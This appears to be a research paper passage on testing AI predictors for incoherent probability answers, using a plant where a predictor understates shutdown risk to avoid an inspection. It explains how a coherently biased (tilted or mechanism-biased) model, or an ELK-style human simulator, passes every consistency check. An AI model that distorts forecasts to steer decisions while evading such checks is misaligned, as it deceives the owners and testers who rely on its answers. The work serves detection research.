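The cap in the linear program is one of several conventions. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides the guaranteed profit by the size of the bets, and considers three ways to size a bet. The neutral size is the stake, the gambler's escrow is the most the bettor could lose, and the bookie's escrow is the most the other side, here the predictor, could lose. The size of a combination of bets is either the sum or the largest of the individual sizes. Using the neutral size with the sum gives the arbitrage profit.

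For the plant, the bettor needs an escrow of 0.10 + 0.88 + 0.92 = 1.90 to bet one unit on each answer, and the predictor needs 0.90 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 1.10. The profit of 0.10 is 0.053 of the bettor's escrow and 0.091 of the predictor's.

Escrow measures are easy to interpret but can mislead when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a predictor gives 0.999 to something logically certain, it can lose at most 0.001 on that ticket, and it is sure to lose all of it. The bookie's escrow measure is therefore 1, the same as for an answer of 0.50, but it drops to 0 when the answer reaches 1. The neutral measure is 0.001 for an answer of 0.999 and 0.50 for an answer of 0.50.

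Dividing by the largest stake instead of the sum lets the bettor place up to one unit on every question. The duality argument then gives the smallest *total* change that restores coherence, which is 0.10 for the plant.

### How the choice of questions changes the number

The measures respond differently when the tester asks more questions. The table uses the same spot distortion, with H at 0.10, not-H at 0.90 and all other answers undistorted. The last row covers all fourteen events formed from C and H that are neither impossible nor certain.

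| Questions asked | Arbitrage profit | Euclidean distance | Root mean square change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, "C and H" | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| H, "C and H", "not-C and H" | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| All fourteen events | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.20 |

The arbitrage profit never falls as questions are added, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, but it need not rise. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about two stocks and found that combining the separate questions about each stock gave only the larger of the two profits. A predictor with one bad contradiction has the same arbitrage profit as a predictor with fifty equally bad, unrelated ones, whereas the Euclidean distance counts all fifty. Averaging has the opposite problem, since a tester can shrink the average by adding easy questions that the predictor answers well.

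Total change is the best of these measures for finding the error. With three questions, raising H to 0.20 or lowering "C and H" to 0.02 would make the set coherent with the same total change. With all fourteen, only one repair has the smallest total change, and it returns H to 0.20 and not-H to 0.80 while leaving every other answer alone. Minimising the largest change instead spreads the correction over many answers. Minimising the total change finds the error only because the other answers are undistorted. If most of them shared the distortion, it would change the undistorted ones.

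Finding the smallest contradictory groups of answers and measuring only those can't work in general. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that no measure can be zero only for coherent sets, change continuously with the answers, and also stay the same when the tester removes an answer that belongs to no smallest contradictory group.

Their counterexample applies to the plant. Suppose a predictor gives 0.52 to "C and H", 0.50 to "C and not-H" and 0.80 to C. The first two answers contradict each other because the events are mutually exclusive and the probabilities add up to 1.02. The answer for C is compatible with each of the others separately, so it belongs to no smallest contradictory group. If the 0.52 is lowered to 0.50, the first two answers no longer contradict each other, but together they imply that C has probability 1, and the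 predictor still gives it 0.80. Arbitrage profit handles this by not satisfying the third property. With the original 0.52, it is 0.010 for the first two answers and 0.073 for all three.

### Rare events and conditional answers

Suppose the plant could also explode. The correct probability of an explosion is 0.002, made up of 0.0012 with a defective component and 0.0008 with a sound one. The predictor returns 0.001 for an explosion and the correct values for the two joint probabilities. It has halved the probability, as it did with the shutdown, but the probabilities here are all a hundred times smaller.

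| Measure | Shutdown | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.033 | 0.00033 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.058 | 0.00058 |
| Squared distance | 0.0033 | 0.00000033 |
| Logarithmic arbitrage metric | 0.019 | 0.00017 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.19 | under 0.02 |
| Profit / gambler's escrow | 0.053 | 0.00050 |
| Profit / bookie's escrow | 0.091 | 0.0010 |
| Total change | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Log-odds gap between H and the sum of its parts | 0.81 | 0.69 |

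Every measure except the last makes the second distortion look negligible. Even the logarithmic metric, which is stricter than arbitrage profit about small probabilities, falls by a factor of more than 100. This matters because the harms people most want a predictor to report honestly are often rare, and Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor by its effect on the log-odds of harm. The log-odds gap, which Potash used, remains large, but it exaggerates small errors in small numbers. Answers of 0.00014 and 0.00016 become 0.0001 and 0.0002 when rounded to four decimals, giving a log-odds gap of 0.69. A tester concerned with rare harms should report the log-odds gap alongside the arbitrage profit, and ask for enough digits to make the gap meaningful.

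Conditional answers can also hide a contradiction. They enter the linear program as tickets that refund the price when the condition is false. Suppose a predictor gives 0.60 to H given C and 0.60 to not-H given C. A bettor who sells both tickets makes 0.20 if C is true and nothing if it is false, so the guaranteed profit is zero. If the predictor also gives C a probability of 0.20, the guaranteed profit rises to only 0.018, compared with 0.10 for the same contradiction between unconditional answers. A tester who asks conditional questions should therefore always ask for the probability of the condition, and should look at the conditional answers separately when the condition is unlikely.

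## Ordinary incoherence and where to set the tolerance

Halving the probability of a shutdown while leaving the linked answers unchanged gives a bettor a guaranteed profit of 0.033. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much profit a predictor's answers allow when it has no goal. All fifteen language models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns gave answers that allowed some profit, and one model's answers allowed six times as much as these distorted answers about the plant. Such incoherence is *ordinary incoherence*, which comes from approximation error, noise or wording.

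### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

A network that learns each conditional probability separately can end up with a set that no joint distribution could produce. Suppose a predictor gives four answers about two propositions, A and B:

- P(A | B) = 0.8 and P(A | not-B) = 0.2
- P(B | A) = 0.6 and P(B | not-A) = 0.4

Any three of these answers fit a joint distribution, but all four together do not. To see why, convert them to odds, p / (1 − p). The odds of A are 4 given B and 0.25 given not-B, so learning B instead of not-B multiplies the odds of A by 16. In the other direction, the odds of B are 1.5 given A and 0.67 given not-A, so A multiplies the odds of B by only 2.25. In any joint distribution the two factors must be equal, because both are the *odds ratio*:

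P(A and B) × P(not-A and not-B) / [P(A and not-B) × P(not-A and B)]

Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged. In the plant's honest table the odds ratio of C and H is 0.12 × 0.72 / (0.08 × 0.08) = 13.5 in both directions. If the first three answers about A and B were right, P(B | not-A) would have to be about 0.09, not 0.4.

A bettor can exploit the mismatch by buying one ticket on "A if not-B" and one on "B if A", and selling one on "A if B" and one on "B if not-A". In every outcome, two of the four tickets are refunded and the other two together gain 0.20. If A and B are both true, for example, the bettor wins 0.40 on "B if A" and loses 0.20 on "A if B". The profit per unit staked is 0.05, which is more than the spot distortion allows.

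The problem arises because the predictor outputs four numbers, and a joint distribution over two propositions has only three free ones. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) applies the same count to masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. A joint distribution over sequences of L words from a vocabulary of size V has V^L − 1 free numbers. A model that predicts one hidden word from all the others has L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), which for ten-word sequences is nearly ten times as many. A model that only predicts the next word has exactly as many free numbers as the joint distribution, so its word probabilities always fit a joint distribution, even before training.

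Statisticians studied this problem long before language models. They call a set of conditional distributions *compatible* if some joint distribution has all of them. According to *An alternative approach for compatibility of two discrete conditional distributions* (2017), Arnold and Press derived necessary and sufficient conditions for compatibility in 1989. *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety* tests compatibility by checking whether a linear program has a solution, much like the search for a Dutch book. In *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization*, Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000) described a model that by design stores a separate conditional distribution for each variable and allows cycles, so A can depend on B while B depends on A.

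A network's conditionals can be incompatible even when its training data are ordinary. Kim (2026) proves in *Path-Dependent Denoising* that a network matching every conditional in the data exactly would assign a text the same probability whatever order it filled in the words. In real networks the probability varies with the order, which Kim attributes to causes such as limited capacity, imperfect optimization and patterns of hidden words that training did not cover. *CONTESTS* (2024) describes a simple masked model whose conditionals all agree because they come from a single table of counts of short word sequences.

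The Scientist AI's Predictor would be exposed to the same problem unless its training objective reached zero.

### Measurements on masked models

Young and colleagues tested the odds-ratio condition on real text. Starting from a sentence such as "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", they considered the alternatives "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". These four phrases involve eight conditional probabilities, and any seven determine the eighth. In 7,431 such sets, the probability that the masked model RoBERTa gave differed from the one implied by its other seven answers by an average of about 0.8 in natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.2. Some implied probabilities were larger than 1. The 20-billion-parameter model UL2 was also inconsistent, choosing different answers to the same multiple-choice exam question 14% of the time when they hid the words in two different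 ways.

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared the two odds ratios in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, using 300 random pairs of word substitutions per model. Across five masked models, the average difference between the logarithms of the ratios was 0.64 to 0.80, compared with 1.96 for the A and B example. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were slightly worse than the smaller ones. The difference for GPT-2 was exactly zero, as it must be for a model that predicts the next word.

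Small contradictions add up over a long text. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) tested LLaDA-2.1-mini, a diffusion language model that can fill in hidden words in any order. Yao scored the same 1,000 passages in several orders, changing the order only within blocks of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average log-probability per token was −3.00 from left to right and −3.49 when the model started with the words it was least sure of. Over a 128-token passage, that difference changes the probability of the same text by a factor of about 10²⁷.

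Ordinary incoherence can vary by topic, so gaps concentrated in one topic are not necessarily more suspicious than gaps everywhere. Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, scored texts from left to right and from right to left with two masked models. If a model had a joint distribution, the two scores would be equal for every text, so Taguchi argues that a nonzero difference measures the model's incompatibility, as exposed by that text. On identical texts, the two models' differences even fell on opposite sides of the neutral point. Larger gaps on questions about shutdowns than on other questions could likewise mean only that the network has learned that subject badly.

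### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Most chatbots can give incoherent answers even though they predict the next word and so have a joint distribution over texts. "Will the plant shut down?" and "Will the plant keep running?" are different texts, so a model can give "yes" a high probability after both.

Andrews and Sarkar measured this kind of incoherence on stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave each model the previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, without the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into fourteen events, as the four worlds of the plant do. The models estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, to four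 decimal places. Because the logical structure is the same, the profits can be compared directly with those for the plant.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, with a mean profit of 0.0021 (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of this. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. The plant's spot distortion would be sixteen times GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit but only a sixth of Mistral Small 3.2's.

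One especially incoherent set contained the same kind of contradiction as the plant example. The stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability given for the whole range. A bettor can make a third of that difference per unit staked.

They used GPT-OSS-120B to study what changes the profit:

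- Linked joint events raised it. When the model also gave probabilities for the sixteen combinations of two stocks' returns, the mean profit rose by 0.0024 compared with asking about each stock separately. To check that this was more than the effect of asking more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight answers. Profits were higher by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days when the joint events added up to one of the other events in the set than when they were scattered.
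- Averaging lowered it only modestly. The model gave the same answer in all five sessions 95% of the time, so most of the contradictions were stable. Finding the same gap in every session therefore does not rule out ordinary incoherence.
- Asking all fourteen questions at once reduced it to about the level expected from rounding. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped, while pairing less closely related events made things worse.

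The profit fell when the prompt included how often past returns had landed in each range, and rose when it included the company's name or a news headline. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise it tenfold. For a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the one-day figure. These long horizons matter because testers will often care about questions that nobody can score for years.

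These results come from one subject, and the experiments on prompts and grouping used one model. Andrews and Sarkar also note that the models might rank differently under another way of asking. A tester should therefore base the tolerance on results from similar questions, asked the same way as in the test, rather than on their numbers. For example, the near-zero profit from asking everything at once is irrelevant to a test that uses separate sessions.

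### Coherence and accuracy

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked the fifteen models by profit and by Brier score, and the rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Coherence separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and 32 of the 105 pairs of models had a statistically clear difference in Brier score, compared with 101 in profit. Several of the models have training data from after the dates in question, which may have improved their Brier scores.

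Paleka and colleagues found weaker correlations on more varied questions. The table shows each measure's correlation with the Brier score, with all ten of their checks combined.

| Measure compared with Brier score | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage metric | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

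Violations thus predicted forecasting accuracy better than exam results did. But this correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that removing one model's contradictions would make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them more consistent, its forecasts did not reliably improve.

Because of the correlation, the reference predictors used to set the tolerance should be about as accurate as the predictor under test. A less accurate reference would make the tolerance too generous. References should not be chosen by how recent or capable they are, since GPT-OSS-120B allowed less profit than the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did.

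### Setting the tolerance

The simplest approach is a fixed threshold. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the logarithmic arbitrage metric is at least 0.01, which is about its value when a model assigns 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its negation. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 24% of the conjunction checks on questions from forecasting websites. Treating each failure as a sign of a goal would therefore produce many false positives.

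A tolerance should instead start from a *reference distribution*, which is the range of profits on similar questions from predictors that nobody has reason to suspect. These can be networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, or the predictor itself on questions where the answer affects nothing, such as shutdowns at invented plants. The tester sets the tolerance so that only a small share of the reference profits exceed it.

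Nobody can certify that the reference predictors have no goals. If they all distort their answers about shutdowns in the same way, their profits will be high and the tolerance will be too lenient. This is a reason to include questions whose answers have no consequences, where a distortion would achieve nothing.

The number of reference sets limits how low a false-alarm rate the tester can claim. For GPT-OSS-120B, a tolerance of 0.01 would have failed 6 of the 100 stock-days, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Even if none had failed, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 3%. Question sets on the same subject also share errors, so ten sets about one plant give less information about the false-alarm rate than ten sets about different plants. Andrews and Sarkar allow for shared errors by treating the two stocks on each date as one group.

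Random errors raise the average profit because the profit can't be negative. Suppose the answers for H, "C and H" and "not-C and H" have no systematic error but vary independently between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap then has a standard deviation of 0.035, and the average profit is 0.009. Averaging each answer over 25 sessions before computing the profit reduces the average profit to 0.002. Averaging doesn't remove errors that are the same in every session, so the tester also needs the reference sets.

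Most alarms can still be false if distortion is rare. Suppose one predictor in a hundred has a goal-driven distortion, and the test flags 80% of these and 6% of the others. Among 10,000 predictors, it would flag 80 distorted and 594 undistorted ones, so a flagged predictor would have only a 12% chance of being distorted. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching 80% of the distorted predictors would raise that chance to 45%.

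The test has to catch any distortion large enough to change the decision that depends on the answer. To prevent the plant's inspection, a distortion has to lower P(H) by 0.05, from 0.20 to the owner's threshold of 0.15. With the three linked questions, the profit is a third of the gap, or 0.017, and a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would catch it. If the honest answer were 0.16, lowering it by 0.01 would be enough, and the profit would be only 0.0033. With a tolerance below that, GPT-OSS-120B would have failed on between 15 and 48 of its 100 stock-days.

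When a decision needs a tighter tolerance than ordinary incoherence allows, the tester can check whether the gap could change the decision. If the direct answer for H is 0.145 and the answers for its two parts add up to 0.16, the direct answer is below the 0.15 decision threshold and the sum is above it. The owner then has a reason to inspect, or at least to ask more questions, whatever caused the gap.

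### Rare harms

The same approach fails for the explosion if the tester uses the arbitrage profit. Halving the explosion's probability from 0.002 to 0.001 yields a profit of about 0.0003, a sixth of GPT-OSS-120B's mean. A tolerance based on that model's ordinary incoherence would pass the distorted answer, even though the error could change an important decision. If the operator had to build a blast wall whenever the probability exceeded 0.0015, the distorted answer would let them avoid building it.

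The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the stock events were not rare, and a predictor's absolute errors are probably smaller on rare events. The tester could shrink the tolerance in proportion to the probability, but that amounts to a relative measure.

The log-odds gap is such a measure, and for the explosion it is 0.69. That would be unusual for the two most coherent models in Potash's experiment, whose gaps averaged about 0.1, but normal for RoBERTa, whose stated and implied log probabilities for words typically differed by 0.8. These figures may not apply to events this rare, so the tester also needs reference sets about rare events.

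Changing the scale doesn't make the answers more precise. If a forecaster estimated each probability from a separate set of simulations, the shutdown gap would reach three standard deviations after about 240 simulations per question, and the explosion gap after about 27,000. A network whose answers are less precise than 27,000 simulations would give will often produce gaps of 0.69 on rare events by chance, and the tester would have to set the tolerance above them.

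Asking about the cause of an explosion can help, because the gap in Bayes' rule doesn't shrink as the event becomes rarer. The honest probability of an explosion given a defective component is 0.006. With the distorted answer of 0.001 for the overall probability of an explosion, Bayes' rule gives 0.20 × 0.006 / 0.001 = 1.20 for the probability of a defective component given an explosion, the same impossible value as for the shutdown. This check also magnifies small errors, so it needs its own reference distribution. For example, an answer of 0.0018 instead of 0.002 would raise the result from 0.60 to 0.67.

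## Why a coherent but biased model passes these tests

A tolerance is only useful if a distortion leaves a gap to measure. The spot distortion leaves one, but a predictor that also changed the linked answers, by the right amounts, would not. The argument has two premises:

1. Every coherence check is a consequence of the answers coming from some joint distribution.
2. A model biased towards an outcome can take all its answers from one joint distribution.

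If both are true, such a model passes every coherence check, however many questions the tester asks.

The first premise follows from how testers derive the checks. The chain rule, Bayes' rule and the rest use only the fact that a proposition's probability is a sum of cells in the joint table, so they hold for any four non-negative numbers that sum to one. The linear program is no stricter, because it only checks whether some joint distribution fits the answers, and the biased model's own table does. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still coherent on any set of events.

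One example is enough to establish the second premise, and two appear below. Asking more questions doesn't expose the bias, because each new answer is another sum or ratio of cells from the same table.

No check that uses only the answers and the logical relations between the questions can catch a coherent but biased model without also failing some honest predictors. Any coherent but biased table of answers would be the honest posterior for someone with a different prior or different records. A check that never fails an honest predictor must pass that person's table, so it must also pass the same table from a biased model. Fluri and colleagues accordingly claim only that failed checks reveal mistakes.

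The argument covers answers about one set of worlds, given in one context. It does not cover comparisons between contexts with different stakes. It also does not cover questions about what would happen if someone replaced the component, because the table alone does not determine the answers.

### Two biased tables

Here are two coherent ways to keep the answer for H below 0.15, the level at which the plant's owner pays for an inspection.

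A *tilted model* multiplies each world's probability by a weight that depends on the outcome, then rescales. Suppose it halves the probability of each shutdown world. The four probabilities become 0.06, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.72, which sum to 0.90, so the model divides each by 0.90.

A *mechanism-biased model* misstates only how likely the outcome is given its causes. For example, it might correctly assign a probability of 0.20 to a component being defective, but put the probability of a shutdown at 0.30 instead of 0.60 if the component is defective, and at 0.05 instead of 0.10 if it is sound.

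| Question | Honest | Tilted | Mechanism-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and H | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| C and not-H | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.140 |
| not-C and H | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| not-C and not-H | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| H | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| H given C | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.300 |
| H given not-C | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| C given H | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
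| C given not-H | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.156 |

Both biased models pass the checks that the spot distortion failed:

- Sum of cells: 0.067 + 0.044 = 0.111 for the tilted model, and 0.060 + 0.040 = 0.100 for the mechanism-biased model.
- Expected evidence: 0.1556 × 0.4286 + 0.8444 × 0.0526 = 0.111, and 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.100.
- Bayes' rule for C given H: 0.1556 × 0.4286 / 0.1111 = 0.60, and 0.20 × 0.30 / 0.10 = 0.60. The spot distortion gave an impossible 1.20 here.

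The arbitrage profit is zero for both models, apart from rounding.

A tester who asked what a shutdown would imply about the component would get the honest 0.60 from either model. The tilted model matches the honest one on any question that assumes H or assumes not-H, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all worlds that agree on H by the same weight, which rescaling cancels.

### What an inspection would reveal

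C is a checkable question, since somebody can open the component and look. The tilted model gives it 0.156 instead of 0.20, because a tilt against shutdowns also lowers the probability of whatever makes shutdowns likely. For any proposition E, the size of the error is

change in P(E) = change in P(H) × [P(E | H) − P(E | not-H)].

For C this is −0.089 × (0.60 − 0.10) = −0.044. A proposition unrelated to shutdowns would show no error at all.

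Opening one component would reveal very little, because either result is possible at both 0.156 and 0.20. If the model biased its answers in the same way for many similar plants, a tester would need to inspect about 325 components before the difference reached two standard errors. The biased forecast also prevents the inspection that would settle C, because the owner doesn't pay for it when H is 0.11. The tester therefore has to arrange inspections that don't depend on the forecast.

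Inspections would never reveal the mechanism-biased model's error, because its answer for C is correct. All its wrong answers involve H, so nobody can score them until it is known whether H happened. A year of outcomes from 64 plants would be enough to tell a 10% shutdown rate from a 20% one at two standard errors, but by then the shutdowns would have happened. If H were a disaster that could happen only once, nobody could measure its rate.

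Checking C therefore does not limit the answer for H, because a coherent table with P(C) = 0.20 can give H any probability from 0 to 1, depending on the two conditional probabilities.

The Scientist AI design might help, because Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. A predictor that met this requirement could not give defective components a 30% chance of causing a shutdown in the future and a 60% chance in the past, and testers can check its answers about the past against records. But the requirement applies to the causal models behind the target posterior. A trained network only approximates that posterior, so it could be accurate about past shutdowns and still be biased about future ones.

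### Tilting as Bayesian inference

Statisticians call the tilted model's reweighting *exponential tilting* because they usually write the weight as an exponential, so one half becomes e^−0.69. This weight halves the odds of a shutdown whatever else one assumes, from 0.25 to 0.125 overall and from 1.5 to 0.75 given a defective component.

The same formula turns up in research on training language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common way of fine-tuning a model by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting it to earn a higher reward. The trainer maximises

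average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the original model's distribution over texts and π is the new one. The KL divergence, KL(π, π₀), is the average of ln(π / π₀) under π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much this costs. The best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z rescales the result so that it sums to one. This is a tilted model with weights exp(r(x) / β).

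*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β × [ln π*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z]. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

In the plant example, worlds take the place of texts and π₀ is the honest table. With β = 1 and a reward of −0.69 for a shutdown and 0 otherwise, the honest table scores −0.139, the mechanism-biased table −0.119 and the tilted table −0.105, which is ln 0.90 and the highest possible score. Training would therefore produce the tilted table if it rewarded a predictor for predicting worlds without shutdowns, penalised it for departing from the honest table, and reached the highest possible score.

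Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update also multiplies each world's probability by a weight and rescales, but its weight is the probability of the evidence in that world. An honest predictor would return the same tilted table if it had also read a reassuring report from an engineer, and such reports were half as likely to appear before a shutdown as otherwise. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell that no such report exists.

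*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the result to models trained to predict, where the pretrained model is the prior and a strong KL penalty keeps the update modest. At the other extreme, Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never swear. Texts with a swear word get weight 0, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. Treating shutdowns the same way would give H a probability of 0 and C a probability of 0.10, and those answers would also be coherent.

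These results concern a distribution over texts, and a language model's answers to linked questions are separate texts, so the results don't show that a predictor trained on such a reward would end up with a tilted table. Rewarding the reply "no" to a question about shutdowns might change that reply without changing the linked ones, which would be a spot distortion.

The Scientist AI design forbids rewards of this kind. But someone could produce the same table by building the bias into the prior or the choice of training data. The biased table would then be, by definition, the correct posterior for that prior and data. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility, but their argument does not cover it.

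### Uninformative answers

A predictor can also be coherent because it ignores the evidence. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that return probabilities for yes-or-no questions, lists of options and ordered scales. The benchmark has 12,000 tests of 50 relations that coherent answers should satisfy. A model passes a test if its answers are within 0.05 of satisfying the relation. The models' coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100.

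Feng also tested a reference program that ignored its input and gave every listed answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than any of the models, although its accuracy was 39.8%, which is chance level.

The program scored below 100 because giving equal probabilities to the options on every question isn't consistent with a single joint distribution. With four options, it gives each 1/4. If the tester merges two of them, it gives each of the resulting three options 1/3, but the merged option should get 1/2. A program that gave equal probabilities to worlds rather than to answer options would not make this mistake. Feng recommends reporting coherence alongside accuracy or calibration.

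A tester can easily detect a model that ignores its input by changing the inspection records and seeing whether the answers change. The problem is harder to notice with the usual test of forecasts, which checks whether events happen as often as predicted. A predictor that always returned the average rates for plants of this type would be coherent, and its 20% forecasts would come true about 20% of the time.

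### A model of what people would believe

A predictor could also answer every question with what a well-informed person would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this failure using an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show if the system takes certain actions. The camera might show the diamond even though a thief has stolen it and tampered with the picture. A second part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

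Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* translates what the predicting part has computed about the room into terms people use. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled, and the training data includes no such cases. If the labellers made any mistakes, the human simulator would fit the labels better.

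Christiano and colleagues assume that people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities define one joint distribution. The human simulator is coherent because it works out that distribution for the person who has seen the video and takes every answer from it. The Alignment Forum post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* similarly defines an idealised human's answer as a function of a Bayesian posterior, and notes that real people make errors. Coherence tests would not catch a model of an idealised person, but they might catch a network that copied people's actual probability judgements, because it would copy their contradictions too.

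Suppose the plant's records contain a vibration pattern that points to a defect, but no engineer would recognise it. The records support a defect probability of 0.20, but an engineer reading them would say 0.05. A predictor that simulated the engineer would give H a probability of 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.125, and the owner wouldn't pay for an inspection. The predictor would still pass the coherence tests, because all its answers would fit one joint probability table.

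Engineers' mistakes could push the answer in either direction, so this distortion is not goal-driven. Opening enough components would also expose it, because 20% of them would be defective instead of 5%. The diamond is a harder case because people check on it through the cameras, and the thief has tampered with them.

Researchers have proposed consistency as a defence against bad reporters. The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the diamond example, ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a family of proposals that rewarded the reporter for answers that helped another AI system with some task. A bad reporter could earn this reward by encoding useful information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Some of these proposals therefore required the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another, so that it could not make up each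 one independently.

The organisation's counterexample is a reporter that picks one possible world from the human's posterior and answers every question as if that world were real. For the plant, it might give C a probability of 1 and H a probability of 0, and its answers to the linked questions would all be consistent with each other. The organisation describes a reporter being able to do this efficiently as an additional pessimistic assumption.

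Bengio and colleagues also rely partly on consistency, arguing that if the Explainer's intermediate statements don't support the conclusion, the probabilities must violate the consistency constraints, and that the training objective penalises this. But the mechanism-biased model's explanation does support its conclusion. A 20% chance of a defect, with a 30% chance of a shutdown if there is one and 5% if there isn't, gives exactly a 10% chance of a shutdown. Only a comparison with the data would show that the 30% and the 5% are wrong.

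The training objective does make that comparison, because it reaches zero only at the posterior, but a tester who has only the answers can't make it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that something inside the network might produce "generally coherent explanations while steering safety-critical outputs". They reply that this would require a sustained pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare and to have a high training loss.

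### The objection from accuracy

In practice, more coherent models have usually been more accurate, as the rankings of Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models showed. Potash found that, within each of his seven models, questions with larger gaps between the direct answer and the decomposition also had larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. If biased models followed the same pattern, a low arbitrage profit would be evidence against bias.

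But these correlations probably exist because the same faults, such as a poor understanding of the subject or sensitivity to wording, make a network's answers both wrong and inconsistent. As far as anyone knows, nothing led the models in these studies to tilt their forecasts of stock returns, or their judgements about invented pumps, towards a particular outcome while keeping them coherent. Such a tilt adds error without adding inconsistency. In the plant example, it moves the answer for H by 0.089 and leaves the profit at zero. A sample without tilted models can't show whether the correlations would hold for them.

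The data can't fully confirm this reply, because nobody checked the fifteen models for bias. Biased models would have appeared coherent but inaccurate, and with a rank correlation of 0.91 there can't have been many of them. That is some evidence about forecasts of stock returns, where the models had nothing obvious to gain from bias, but hardly any about questions where an answer could prevent an inspection.

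A more capable network is also likely to keep a biased table more consistent, unless doing so takes too much computation. If two predictors had mean profits of 0.002 and 0.02 on questions about plants, a tester could reasonably expect the more coherent one to make fewer ordinary mistakes, but would have no reason to think it less likely to be biased.

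## Choosing which linked questions to ask

Asking more questions doesn't expose a tilted model, because all its answers come from one table. A spot distortion leaves a gap only in sets that include the distorted answer. For example, a tester who asks only about pump failures won't learn that the predictor halves its answers about shutdowns. There are far too many questions to ask them all on a limited budget.

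### How many questions there are

With n yes-or-no propositions there are 2ⁿ worlds. A conjunction can include each proposition as true, include it as false or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ − 1 non-empty conjunctions. In a conditional question, each proposition can appear on either side of "given", as true or as false, or be absent. That makes 5ⁿ combinations, or 5ⁿ − 2 × 3ⁿ + 1 after removing those with nothing on one or both sides.

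| Propositions | Worlds | Conjunctions | Conditional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 9,647,528 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | about 95 trillion |

Questions containing "or" multiply faster still. Two propositions gave the plant's fourteen events, but three give 254 and four give 65,534.

Andrews and Sarkar used 365,100 queries in their whole study. Asking one model every conditional question about ten propositions would take 26 times as many.

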